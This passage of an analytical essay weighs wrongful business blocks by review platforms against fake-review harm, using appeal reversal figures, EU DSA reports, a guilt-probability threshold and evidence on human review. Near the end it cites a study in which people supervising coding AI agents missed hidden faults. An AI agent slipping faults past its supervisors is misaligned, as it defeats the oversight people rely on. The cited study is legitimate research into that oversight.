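| Appeal | 990 | 450 | 1,440 |
| Win | 594 | 45 | 639 |

The platform reverses 639 of 1,440 appeals, or 44%. Those reversals are 4.6% of all blocks. The true share of wrongful blocks is 35.5%, so 44% is too high an estimate and 4.6% is far too low.

A much more accurate platform could report the same 44% reversal rate. Suppose it also blocked 13,950 businesses, but only 700 of them, or 5%, were innocent. If 80% of the innocent owners appealed and 90% of them won, while 5% of the guilty owners appealed and 5% of them won, the platform would still reverse 44% of appeals. The reversal rate alone doesn't show which platform is more accurate, because it also depends on who appeals and how well the platform decides the appeals.

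Few owners are likely to appeal, because they may miss the email, assume that nobody will read a reply, or find that a 30-day restriction is nearly over before the paperwork is ready. Some guilty owners may appeal because they lose nothing by trying. But innocent owners have more reason to appeal and better evidence to send, so the share of wrongful blocks is probably higher among appeals than among all blocks, though nobody outside the platform knows how much higher.

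### Reversals as a minimum

Reversals are more useful for establishing a minimum number of mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), whose three authors work at Meta, develops this idea for removed content in general. If a platform concedes on appeal that it shouldn't have removed something, that removal was a mistake, so the number of concessions is a minimum for the total number of mistakes. It doesn't matter that few people appeal or that those who do are unusual, because any mistakes that weren't appealed can only add to the total.

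The argument assumes that each reversal concerns a decision in the group under study and that the platform counts it only once. It also assumes that the second reviewer saw the same evidence as the first and applied the same policy just as strictly. Finally, it assumes that the platform reversed the decision because it concluded that the first decision was wrong, rather than restoring a post out of goodwill or because its policy had since changed.

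Agarwal and colleagues use the minimum to check whether a platform has stayed within its error budget, their term for the share of wrong removals it has declared it will accept. In their hypothetical example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 on appeal, conceding that 4.7% were wrong. If its error budget was 3%, or 30,000 removals, it has exceeded it. The platform could object that some of the reversals weren't genuine concessions, but it would have to show this for more than 17,000 of them, or 36.2%, to bring the count within budget.

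The check doesn't require every appeal to be in, because the count of reversals can only grow. In the illustration, the platform passes 30,000 reversals when about 64% of its eventual total have arrived. A worse platform, with an eventual total of 150,000, would reach 30,000 at 20%.

A platform that stays within its limit on reversals hasn't shown that its decisions are good. It may have few reversals because few people appealed, or because the second reviewers, who usually share the first system's rules and training, repeated its mistakes. It could also reduce reversals by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrong removals. The platform also has to set the limit in advance, which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't require.

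The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that it doesn't define accuracy. A platform could measure it as the share of its decisions that it never reversed. By that measure, the platform in the table above would be 95.4% accurate, although more than a third of its blocks were wrongful.

The paper is theoretical and reports no evaluation, so it doesn't show that a platform can match its reversals to its decisions well enough to run the check. The mathematics is simple and looks right if the assumptions hold, but one of them is a serious problem for blocked businesses.

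The minimum excludes reversals that rest on new evidence, because the second reviewer is then deciding a different case. Appeals by businesses often depend on such evidence. The restaurant owner can send a link to the television programme, or messages from somebody who threatened to post fake reviews, which the platform's logs didn't contain. A platform that lifts the block after seeing this evidence may have judged the logs reasonably and still blocked an innocent restaurant.

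Suppose 450 of the 594 innocent owners in the table won because they sent new evidence. Only 144 reversals would then count as genuine concessions, about 1% of the 13,950 blocks. The platform would stay within a 3% error budget even though 35.5% of its blocks were wrongful. Agarwal and colleagues define a mistake as a departure from the platform's own standard on the evidence it had, so their method would be working as designed. But the method would leave out most of the cases in which the platform could have avoided a wrongful block by asking the owner first.

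A platform could get round this by separately counting reversals in which new evidence showed that the business was innocent. Adding these to the ordinary concessions would give a minimum number of wrongful blocks. Some guilty owners would presumably forge documents, so the platform would have to check a sample and reduce the count accordingly.

### Reversal rates in the EU

Since July 2025, the largest platforms have had to report their moderation in the EU in a common format. The first of these reports came out in February 2026 and a second round followed in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the data on users' complaints against moderation decisions from the February reports, which cover the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million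 complaints and fully or partly reversed themselves in 17.7 million, or 39.1%.

| Platform | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but reported no outcomes for them, so they aren't in the total. Maynard's table has no row for Google Maps. The Amazon row covers complaints of every kind, so it doesn't show how often Amazon reverses penalties for fake reviews.

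The reversal rate covers only decisions that somebody contested, so Maynard is too generous in calling it the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". The rates also don't show that SHEIN makes ten times as many mistakes as YouTube. The three shopping services have the highest rates, and contested product listings probably account for much of that. A seller may get a listing back by sending a missing document or correcting a description, even if the original removal wasn't a mistake.

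YouTube's low reversal rate is equally hard to interpret. YouTube suspended people about 1.5 million times for making "manifestly unfounded complaints", far more than any other platform. Its users may file an unusual number of hopeless appeals, which would lower the reversal rate however good the original decisions were. Or YouTube may be unusually strict with people who complain, and some of those it suspended may have had valid complaints.

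How a platform counts appeals also affects its approval rate. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. It reports an approval rate of 42%, but the rate is 47% without the duplicates.

The common format hasn't made the reports fully reliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the February reports of the eight largest social networks and found problems of formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all of them. YouTube, for example, claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Platforms also revise their reports. Snap replaced its original report with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) after about a month.

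We also can't easily turn these figures into the minimum that Agarwal and colleagues describe. The eight social networks sent the EU's public database 630 million records of moderation decisions for the same six months, but the 17.7 million reversals don't all come from those decisions. They include reversals by shopping sites and other services outside the eight. Some also concern decisions made before July, and people were still contesting decisions from December after the period ended. To get a valid minimum, we would have to follow one set of decisions until the appeals against them are finished.

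### Winning because the platform sent nothing

People in the EU who lose their appeal to a platform can take the dispute to an independent body, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

The 85.5% in Maynard's figures may well include many cases that platforms lost by default, since he doesn't separate them. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, does separate them in its *Transparency Report* (2026). It is based in Ireland and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it issued about 10,300 decisions. In 7,378 of them, or 72%, the platform hadn't sent the disputed content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. It examined the content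 in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. If we include the defaults, the platforms lost 88% of the time.

Of the disputes the Centre handles, account suspensions are the most similar to blocking a business, but it has the least evidence on them. Users sent it more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which over 5,000 fell within its remit and contained enough information. By the end of March 2026, it had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of these cases, and it overturned around 35% of those suspensions. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

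The Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may rule for the user by default. Nobody at the Centre has seen the post, so a default ruling doesn't establish whether the suspension was right or wrong. A user who was wrongly suspended has also been denied a proper review.

Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Jahangir in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (2025) that platforms sometimes fail to send the content because they can't find it, and sometimes refuse to share it, for instance because they dispute the Centre's right to hear the case. In Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*, he says that platforms often blame "operational limitations". A platform might also withhold the content because it knows it can't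 defend its decision, but the defaults don't show how often that happens.

Because so much evidence is missing, the share of suspensions that were wrong could be almost anything. Suppose the Centre decided 150 suspension cases on the evidence and found 52 suspensions wrong and 98 right. If every other suspension among the 5,000 eligible disputes was justified, about 1% were wrong. If none of the others was justified, 98% were wrong. The true share can't be inferred from the 35% found wrong in the decided cases, because the cases in which platforms sent the content may differ from the rest.

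We can also learn little about fake reviews from these cases. Most of the eligible suspensions concerned the platforms' rules on accounts, followed by nudity and by fraud and scams, and the Centre doesn't cover Google Maps, Tripadvisor or Amazon. An outside body can sometimes judge from a single post whether somebody broke a rule on hate speech, but it would need records of many reviewers' accounts to judge whether a restaurant bought forty reviews, and a platform would probably be even slower to hand those over.

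### Counting deleted five-star reviews

Localo, which sells review-monitoring software to business owners, published *335,520 Deleted Google Reviews Analyzed (2026 Update)*. The report covers reviews that disappeared from 22,292 business profiles between November 2023 and January 2026. Localo found that 89.1% of these reviews had five stars, and it warns owners that "the reviews you worked hardest to earn" are the most likely to disappear.

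The 89.1% doesn't support that warning because it doesn't account for how many of all reviews have five stars. Suppose 900,000 of a million reviews have five stars, and Google deletes 10,000 reviews, of which 8,910 have five stars. Google would have deleted 0.99% of the five-star reviews and 1.09% of the others, so five-star reviews would have been slightly less likely to be deleted. If only 600,000 of the million had five stars, Google would have deleted 1.49% of them and 0.27% of the others, and Localo's warning would be right. Localo says in its note on method that its findings describe deleted reviews, not Google's reviews in general.

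The 89.1% also doesn't show how many deletions were mistakes. A filter that worked perfectly would delete mostly five-star reviews, because businesses buy those to raise their ratings, but so would a filter that deleted genuine praise at random.

Some of the reviews may have been deleted for reasons other than suspected fraud. Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany* says that Google removes reviews there after valid defamation complaints. Google's *Appeal Maps user-generated content policy enforcement actions* says that a review can also disappear because of other activity on the reviewer's account. Reviewers also sometimes delete their own reviews.

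Localo also reports that deletions in its data grew 28-fold between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from 5,529 to 154,421. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles* lists Google's yearly totals, which rose about 70% over those two years, from 170 million to 292 million. Google's totals include reviews it blocked before anyone saw them, so deletions of published reviews may have grown faster. But the 28-fold rise probably reflects, at least in part, growth in the number of profiles Localo was watching.

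Even a reliable count of wrongly deleted reviews wouldn't show how many businesses were wrongly blocked. In Localo's data, 63% of the profiles lost one to five reviews. That may well hurt a small restaurant, but customers could still find it, read its other reviews and add their own.

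## What a wrongful block costs and what fake reviews cost

Whether a platform should have blocked a group of businesses depends on how many are innocent, how much a wrongful block harms the owner, and how much harm a rightful one prevents. If a third are innocent, that may be tolerable when the block stops new reviews for a weekend but intolerable when it is a permanent ban.

### When a livelihood is at stake

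Owners often say that a block threatens their livelihood. How far that is true depends on four things we can measure: the share of their income that comes through the platform, how long the block lasts, whether customers can reach them another way, and whether they can make up the loss later. Without the last of these, the estimate is a simple product:

$$\text{loss} = \text{monthly income} \times \text{share through the platform} \times \text{share with no other route} \times \text{months}$$

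The table applies this to three invented businesses that each lose a page for one month. The chain has twenty branches and loses the page for one of them.

| | Chain restaurant | Sole-trader photographer | New online seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 200,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that comes through the page | 1% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of that with no other route | 50% | 80% | 100% |
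| Loss | 1,000 | 2,240 | 1,000 |
| Loss as a share of income | 0.5% | 56% | 100% |

The chain and the new seller lose the same amount of money, but the chain will hardly notice, while the seller will have nothing to live on that month. A milder block, such as freezing only new reviews, would change all three columns. Most customers would still find the page, and the losses would be a small fraction of those shown.

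The three also differ in how well they recover. Diners return to the chain's branch once its page is back. Couples book a wedding photographer months ahead, so a block in January can leave Saturdays in June empty, and the photographer can't sell those dates later. The new seller's loss may compound. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) models Amazon's marketplace, where each product's sales over the previous two weeks affect both its search ranking and the number of new reviews it gets. A seller who sells nothing for a month would return to a lower ranking, with fewer recent reviews than its competitors. The model wasn't built to study blocks, so it doesn't estimate how long recovery would take.

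The Queensland Small Business Commissioner's *Meta shutdowns* advises owners to keep a range of other sales and marketing options. This helps a hairdresser, who can keep regular customers' phone numbers, much more than a wedding photographer, who constantly needs new customers because most couples hire one only once. Besides advertising, some businesses take orders or bookings through Facebook and Instagram, according to the Small Business Development Corporation, a Western Australian government body.

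### What owners say they lost

The most detailed recent accounts of losses come from owners whom Meta banned from Facebook or Instagram for alleged violations other than fake reviews. Their cases show what losing a platform can do to a small business, but not how often enforcement against fake reviews has the same effect.

FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) describes two cases from New Zealand. In one, Meta suspended Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer in Invercargill, in May, with a notice about exploiting others for profit. He thinks the cause was a post earlier that day seeking a paid babysitter. He could no longer answer enquiries or pause his advertisements, and by the end of October Meta had charged him $1,319.39 for them. He estimated that he had also missed bookings worth over $6,000, but we don't know what share of his usual income that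 was. The advertising charges are firmer than this estimate, and they show that a blocked business can keep paying for advertisements while it is unable to answer the customers they attract.

Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach, was locked out of her accounts for nine months. She learned that footage of her toddler running around at a beach had triggered the lockout. She also paid $200 to someone who promised to get her account back, which she now considers a scam. FutureFive gives no figure for her lost income.

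New Zealand's business ministry had forwarded 457 such matters to Meta since September 2025, but they came from only about 192 people and businesses. The ministry doesn't know how many accounts Meta restored, so it is unclear how many of the 192 were wrongly blocked. The minister who set up the scheme told the national broadcaster, RNZ (2025), that Meta had acknowledged suspending more accounts than it should but had given him no numbers.

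A short ban can cost money too. In RNZ's *Business owner claims he lost money after Facebook and Instagram accounts banned* (2026), a Wellington nail salon owner got his accounts back within days, after writing to an email address that Meta doesn't publish. He said the ban had still cost the salon money, but gave no amount. Many customers contacted him directly, which must have limited the damage, but they thought something was wrong with him or the business. A public warning about fake reviews could make customers think the same of an innocent restaurant.

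*Small Business Takes On Meta* (Santa Monica Daily Press, 2026), written by the owner under a pseudonym, describes a 155-day ban on a new sideline selling stickers of people's pets. Meta restricted the business for "automation-related activity" a few days after the owner's partner used an AI browser tool to set up the account. Meta may therefore have been right about what happened, and the complaint is that the penalty was disproportionate. The business had taken some orders but had barely started, so it had no established sales record to compare with the 155 days.

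In Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism*, a Colorado woman said she once made over $5,000 a month from social media. That was her income at one point in the past, so we can't estimate her losses by multiplying it by the length of her ban.

The closest case on a review platform is even weaker evidence. In October 2026 the owner of Singh's Dining, a London restaurant, wrote on X that Google was accepting fake one-star reviews of his restaurant while customers' genuine five-star reviews did not appear. According to NDTV Profit's *Google Review Glitch Hits Singh's Dining Restaurant Business* (2026), he also owed rent and his landlord was threatening to take him to court. Nobody has verified his claim about the reviews, and a restaurant can fall behind on rent for other reasons.

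These stories reached the press because they were bad, so we can't use them to estimate what a typical wrongful block costs, but they do show how long one can last. Bruce Billson, a former Australian minister for small business, said in an interview published by the country's small business ombudsman, ASBFEO (2024), that after one or two further attempts to get help from the platform, "those weeks quickly can become months".

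### What ratings and visibility are worth

Many blocks leave a business open but hide its ratings. Controlled studies give some idea of how much sales depend on ratings. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had 10,000 people in the United Kingdom choose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. Adding one star to the worst product's rating raised demand for it by 38%.

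On the real Amazon, the effect of ratings is harder to isolate because sellers who buy reviews also cut prices and advertise more. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions behaved like other buyers of fake reviews but didn't get the usual boost to their ratings. By comparing the two groups, the researchers could attribute a significant improvement in sales rank to the fake reviews themselves. A summary published by the American Association for Physician Leadership gives 12.5% as the average improvement in sales rank after sellers bought reviews. Sales rank is a product's position relative to other products, so this figure doesn't mean 12.5% more revenue.

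These studies measured the effect of rising ratings. Hiding a restaurant's ratings could have a larger or smaller effect. He and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that reviews matter more to small independent firms than to well-known brands. This fits the contrast between the photographer and the chain, because people know what a chain serves before they look at its rating.

### What fake reviews cost buyers and honest rivals

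Akesson and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to measure how fake reviews harm shoppers. Participants chose a product from a range of headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners. Each range included one product that the consumer organisation Which?, the study's funder, had rated "Don't Buy" and another it had rated "Best Buy". Without fake reviews, about one in ten participants picked the "Don't Buy" product. Inflated star ratings raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and fake written reviews raised it by about 6 more, to over a fifth.

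To estimate what these mistakes cost, the researchers gave another 1,000 people accurate information about the products and asked what they would pay for each. If someone would pay $30 for the best headphones and $10 for the worst, fake reviews that lead them to choose the worst cost them $20. The average loss across all participants, including those who chose well, was about 12 cents per dollar spent.

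The real average is probably lower, because in the experiment one product in five had fake reviews and it was always the worst one. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi and colleagues estimate the loss on Amazon itself by comparing the market with a simulation of it without fake reviews, using data on sellers known to have bought fake reviews and their close competitors. The average shopper's loss is 24 cents in the 2024 draft's overview and 15 cents in its results. The larger figure is about 1% of the median price. The loss is small partly because honest sellers cut their prices to compete, which benefits everybody who still buys from them.

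Honest sellers bear most of the cost. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which covers the 2025 version of the study, reports that sellers who buy reviews sell 27.2% more units on average, while honest sellers sell 4.4% fewer. The 2024 draft has similar percentages and estimates that, across the simulated sample, fake reviews cost shoppers about $1.1 million and honest sellers about $4.3 million in profit, while the sellers who bought them gained about $3.7 million. These totals come from a model, and the draft's figures don't all agree, but shoppers' losses would have to be several times larger to exceed those of honest sellers.

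Some of the honest sellers' loss comes from general mistrust, which blocking one cheat won't remove. Shoppers know that fake reviews exist but can't tell which products have them, so they trust good ratings less on every product. In the 2024 draft, mistrust alone accounts for about a third of the honest sellers' lost profit. UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the later version suggests that the share is larger.

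*Suspicious Perfection* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains how purchased ratings can make a perfect score less informative than a slightly lower one. Suppose 100 sellers honestly earn five stars and 90 of them are good, while 80% of the sellers at 4.7 stars are good. If another 100 sellers, only half of them good, buy their way up to five stars from a much lower rating, then 140 of the 200 five-star sellers are good, or 70%. A careful shopper should now prefer a seller with 4.7 stars, and the 90 good sellers who earned five stars honestly lose the advantage of their rating.

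Sherry He and colleagues found that after sellers stopped buying fake reviews, one-star reviews became much more common, particularly for new products, and included more complaints about quality. According to a summary for the American Association for Physician Leadership, within eight weeks of the last purchase, average ratings had fallen by 6.3% and sales ranks had worsened by 21.5%. Some economists have argued that fake reviews could do little harm, or even help, because a few purchased reviews might get a good new product noticed, much as advertising would. If that were the usual pattern, real customers would have kept giving high ratings after the purchases stopped. Some disappointed customers may have been correcting an inflated rating rather than describing a terrible product, but that also means the fake reviews had misled them.

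The harm from fake reviews may be growing. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that Amazon's short AI-generated summaries of customer opinions give fake reviews too much weight. After Amazon introduced the summaries, sellers who manipulated reviews improved their sales rank compared with competitors. The study relies on proxies for which products probably have fake reviews, but it reports the same bias under several of them.

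Speed matters because cheats benefit early. In He and colleagues' data, Amazon eventually deleted about half the reviews of products that had bought some, but took over 100 days on average, while the boost to ratings lasted two to four weeks. By the time Amazon acted, many sellers had made their money, and their honest competitors could not recover the lost sales. Many of those competitors are small businesses too, as are many of the cheats, since almost none of the sellers buying reviews were well-known brands.

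### Extortion, where waiting does the damage

Fake negative reviews can harm a small business within hours. The Irish Times' *‘Reviews are a big part of our industry’* (2026) reports that a business owner in Cork stopped using a foreign marketing agency and got ten negative reviews within an hour. The agency then offered to remove them for €3,000. The owner of a Dublin removals firm received a WhatsApp message offering to remove one review for €100.

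Ten such reviews do more harm to a business that has few others. A café with twenty five-star reviews would fall from 5 to 3.7 stars, but a shop with a thousand would still average 4.96. In Singapore, somebody flooded the electronics chain Gain City with one-star reviews for two weeks, and strangers then offered its employees a removal service. The Straits Times' *Gain City flooded with negative 1-star Google reviews over 2 weeks* reports that some showrooms' ratings dropped from 5 to 4.9. For a sole trader, even one bad review can be serious. The Irish Times quotes a marketing adviser who says that brides turned away from a wedding photographer because of one bad review among otherwise high ratings. That review was genuine, but a fake one would presumably have had the same effect.

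If the platform takes three weeks to investigate, the café spends three weeks at 3.7 stars, and its owner may decide that paying the extortionist is cheaper. This is a strong argument for quick automatic action against the reviews and the accounts that posted them. Because the café is the victim, the argument doesn't support quick action against it beyond a short freeze on new reviews to protect it.

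Rivals have a weaker motive for such attacks than extortionists do, at least on Amazon. Gandhi and colleagues found that buying negative reviews for a competitor was generally far less profitable than buying positive ones for oneself. Most of the customers an attacker drives away may go to other sellers, and the attacker also has to pay for the competitor's product, which a café's rival doesn't have to do.

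### How likely guilt must be

We can now work out how likely guilt has to be before a block does more good than harm. Let $H$ be the harm that a block does if the business is innocent, and $B$ the harm that it prevents if the business is guilty. If the probability of guilt is $p$, the block prevents $pB$ of harm on average and causes $(1-p)H$. It is worth imposing when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

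The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Harm if innocent ($H$) | Harm prevented if guilty ($B$) | Guilt must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day pause | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Thirty-day block | 9,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| Permanent removal | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

Suppose the platform's software has a precision of 64.5%, as in the earlier example, and nothing distinguishes one flagged business from another. This evidence justifies pausing the flagged businesses for three days, which would do a little good, worth about 87 per business. It rules out blocking them for thirty days, which would do a net harm of 1,260 each, and removing them permanently, which would do a net harm of 25,500 each.

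If the platform can tell strong cases from weak ones, it has to apply the 75% threshold to each case rather than to the average. Suppose it is 90% sure about 80 businesses and 40% sure about another 20. If it blocked all 100 for thirty days, 80% of the blocks would be right on average, which is above the threshold. It still shouldn't block the 20, because 40% is too low to justify blocking any of them.

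In the table, the cost to an innocent owner ($H$) grows faster with the length of the block than the harm prevented ($B$). A three-day pause costs the owner 100 a day, and a thirty-day block costs 300 a day. The owner can live on existing bookings and savings at first, but later misses the rent or has to let staff go. If the business closes, it doesn't reopen when the platform admits its mistake. The harm prevented stays at 100 a day until the total stops growing, because most campaigns end by themselves. The boost that sellers bought on Amazon faded within one or two months, so removing a seller permanently prevents little more harm from that campaign than removing it for a season.

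A seller who would keep running fake-review campaigns does more harm the longer it stays on the platform, and a severe penalty may deter other sellers who hear about it. Deterrence belongs in $B$ and could make it much larger, but none of these studies measures it. $H$ is also limited, because an owner stops losing money after finding another way to reach customers.

$B$ should include only the harm that a block prevents and a milder measure would not. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, a general notice on how to spot fake reviews reduced shoppers' losses by 44% without accusing any seller. If a platform already shows such a notice, blocking a guilty seller can save shoppers only the remaining 56%. If the platform has also deleted the fake reviews, the block prevents even less. Innocent waiters also lose shifts when a platform blocks a guilty restaurant, and we should subtract that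 loss from $B$.

No platform knows these quantities precisely. If $B$ for the thirty-day block were between 1,000 and 9,000 instead of exactly 3,000, the required probability would be between 50% and 90%. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing measures than for setting an exact threshold. It also compares blocking only with not blocking, and leaves out the option of waiting for human review.

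### Can small losses outweigh a livelihood?

Some people will object to the rule because it adds up everybody's losses. If 60,000 shoppers lose 15 cents each, together they lose $9,000, as much as the innocent owner loses in a thirty-day block. But the owner may lose the business, while none of the shoppers will remember the 15 cents. They would say a platform shouldn't take away one person's living to save other people a trivial amount each, however many people there are.

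Leaving out shoppers' losses from fake reviews raises the required probability only slightly. In the simulation by Gandhi and colleagues, shoppers bore about a fifth of the combined losses of shoppers and honest sellers. Cutting $B$ by a fifth for the thirty-day block, from 3,000 to 2,400, raises the required probability from 75% to 79%.

An objector could reply that honest sellers' losses are mostly small too, since losing 5% of profit is unpleasant but not ruinous. That is true of the average seller, but an average doesn't show how many honest sellers lost enough to close, and a restaurant next door to a cheat may lose far more than 5%. If we counted only ruinous losses, a platform could hardly ever block a cheat for thirty days, and the cheat's honest competitors would keep losing sales indefinitely. Few of them would accept that to protect other sellers' livelihoods, since their own depend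 on the ratings too.

A better way to account for the objection is to give more weight to losses that threaten someone's living. If we give these losses three times the weight, the thirty-day block requires a 90% probability of guilt instead of 75%, and permanent removal requires 96%. The three-day pause still requires 50%, provided it doesn't cause the owner serious hardship. It would need stronger evidence for a caterer whose busiest weekend of the year falls within those three days.

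## What a human reviewer can correct

The rule for deciding when a block does more good than harm treats the probability of guilt as given. A person who examines the case first might revise that probability, and could clear some of the honest businesses that the software flagged. The number cleared depends on the kind of review, because platforms use "human review" to describe several different jobs.

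### Different jobs with the same name

Suppose the software has flagged the restaurant for its forty reviews and recommended hiding all its ratings for 30 days. An employee may look at the case before the platform hides the ratings, after the owner appeals, or months later, when the platform randomly samples old cases to measure its error rate.

| | Before the block | On appeal | By sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
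| Who benefits | Every innocent business that the reviewer clears | Innocent owners who appeal and win | Mostly businesses flagged in future |
| Loss that an innocent owner avoids | All of it | Whatever remains of the block | Usually none |
| Owner's explanation | Missing unless the platform asks | Included if the form has room for it | Missing unless the investigator asks |

The employee also needs the power to stop the block, and procedure can weaken that power. If clearing a business takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval, while confirming the block takes one click, a busy employee will tend to confirm. The employee also needs evidence beyond the fraud score, such as the reviewers' account histories, and enough time to read it. Spending thirty seconds on each of the forty reviewers takes twenty minutes, so an employee who closes the case in two minutes can't have read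 most of their histories. An appeal adds less if the same employee decides it, or if a second employee reads the first one's conclusion before forming a view.

Rules on human oversight often leave these details open. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) covers 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a phrase with its own legal meaning, and fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", and none of those defines the word. They do suggest that the reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output.

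### Telling a review from a signature

A simpler test of human review is whether the outcome would change if the software's verdict were wrong. Suppose the employee sees only a fraud score of 97 and a button marked "confirm". A guilty restaurant and an innocent one with the same score look identical on that screen, so even a conscientious employee will treat them alike, and clicking the button doesn't count as reviewing the decision.

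A platform can run this test by mixing cases with known answers into the queue. The test needs both guilty and innocent businesses, because a reviewer who cleared everyone would get a perfect score on innocent businesses alone. The table applies three kinds of review to the earlier example, in which the software flagged 4,950 innocent businesses and 9,000 guilty ones.

| Reviewer | Innocent blocked | Guilty blocked | Precision |
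|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 4,950 | 9,000 | 64.5% |
| Clears 5% of cases at random | 4,703 | 8,550 | 64.5% |
| Clears 60% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty | 1,980 | 8,100 | 80.4% |

The second reviewer overrules the software about 700 times without improving the results. This is a problem for the official guidance, cited by Green, that treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent disagreement shows that reviewers have some power, but not that they use it on the right cases. The third reviewer raises precision above the 75% required for a thirty-day block under the invented costs.

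A technical fault once created something close to this test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines child-welfare staff who used a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The fault made some of the scores wrong, but the staff could still see the correct family history in their own records and were free to contradict the score. This reduced the effect of the errors, even though the staff apparently had not discovered the fault. A fraud reviewer who had only the score would have no other evidence to check it against.

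### How well people check software

Experiments are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On their standardised scale, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer would normally do before a platform blocks a business.

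In one of the experiments, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and people who saw the software's prediction 69%. This last group would have done better to accept every prediction. When the same set-up was used with photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and people who saw its prediction 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the software at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

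That analysis is now partly out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022–23. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger analysis of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It draws on 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The loss figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

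Neither analysis shows that reviewers increase wrongful blocks. The accuracy measure in the hotel experiment gave false accusations and missed fakes equal weight, but under the hypothetical costs of a thirty-day block, clearing one innocent business is worth letting three guilty ones go. A reviewer could therefore lower the platform's overall accuracy and still do some good.

### Reading the reviews isn't enough

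A reviewer who only reads the forty reviews will probably do very little good. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 288 people in the UK read 50 Amazon reviews, half of them genuine and half written by ChatGPT. They were right 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. They called 34.2% of the genuine reviews fake and 35.8% of the fake ones fake.

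At those rates, an employee would mark about 14 of the restaurant's forty reviews as fake whether customers or a machine had written them all, so the employee would learn almost nothing about the restaurant from the count. Genuine five-star reviews might be misjudged even more often, since participants were especially likely to reject genuine reviews with high ratings. Accuracy was no higher when participants took longer or felt more confident. The seven language models that Meng and colleagues tested did no better, though these were models from early 2025.

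The participants were ordinary members of the public, with about twelve seconds per review and no account histories. A trained investigator with the platform's logs should do better. The experiment also defined "fake" as machine-written rather than paid for. These can differ because an honest diner may use a chatbot to tidy up her wording and a paid reviewer may write without one.

People can also check many things and still miss the one that matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more faults on some than on others. An employee could likewise open all forty reviewers' profiles, find that most are new, and confirm the block without checking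 whether the restaurant had been on television.

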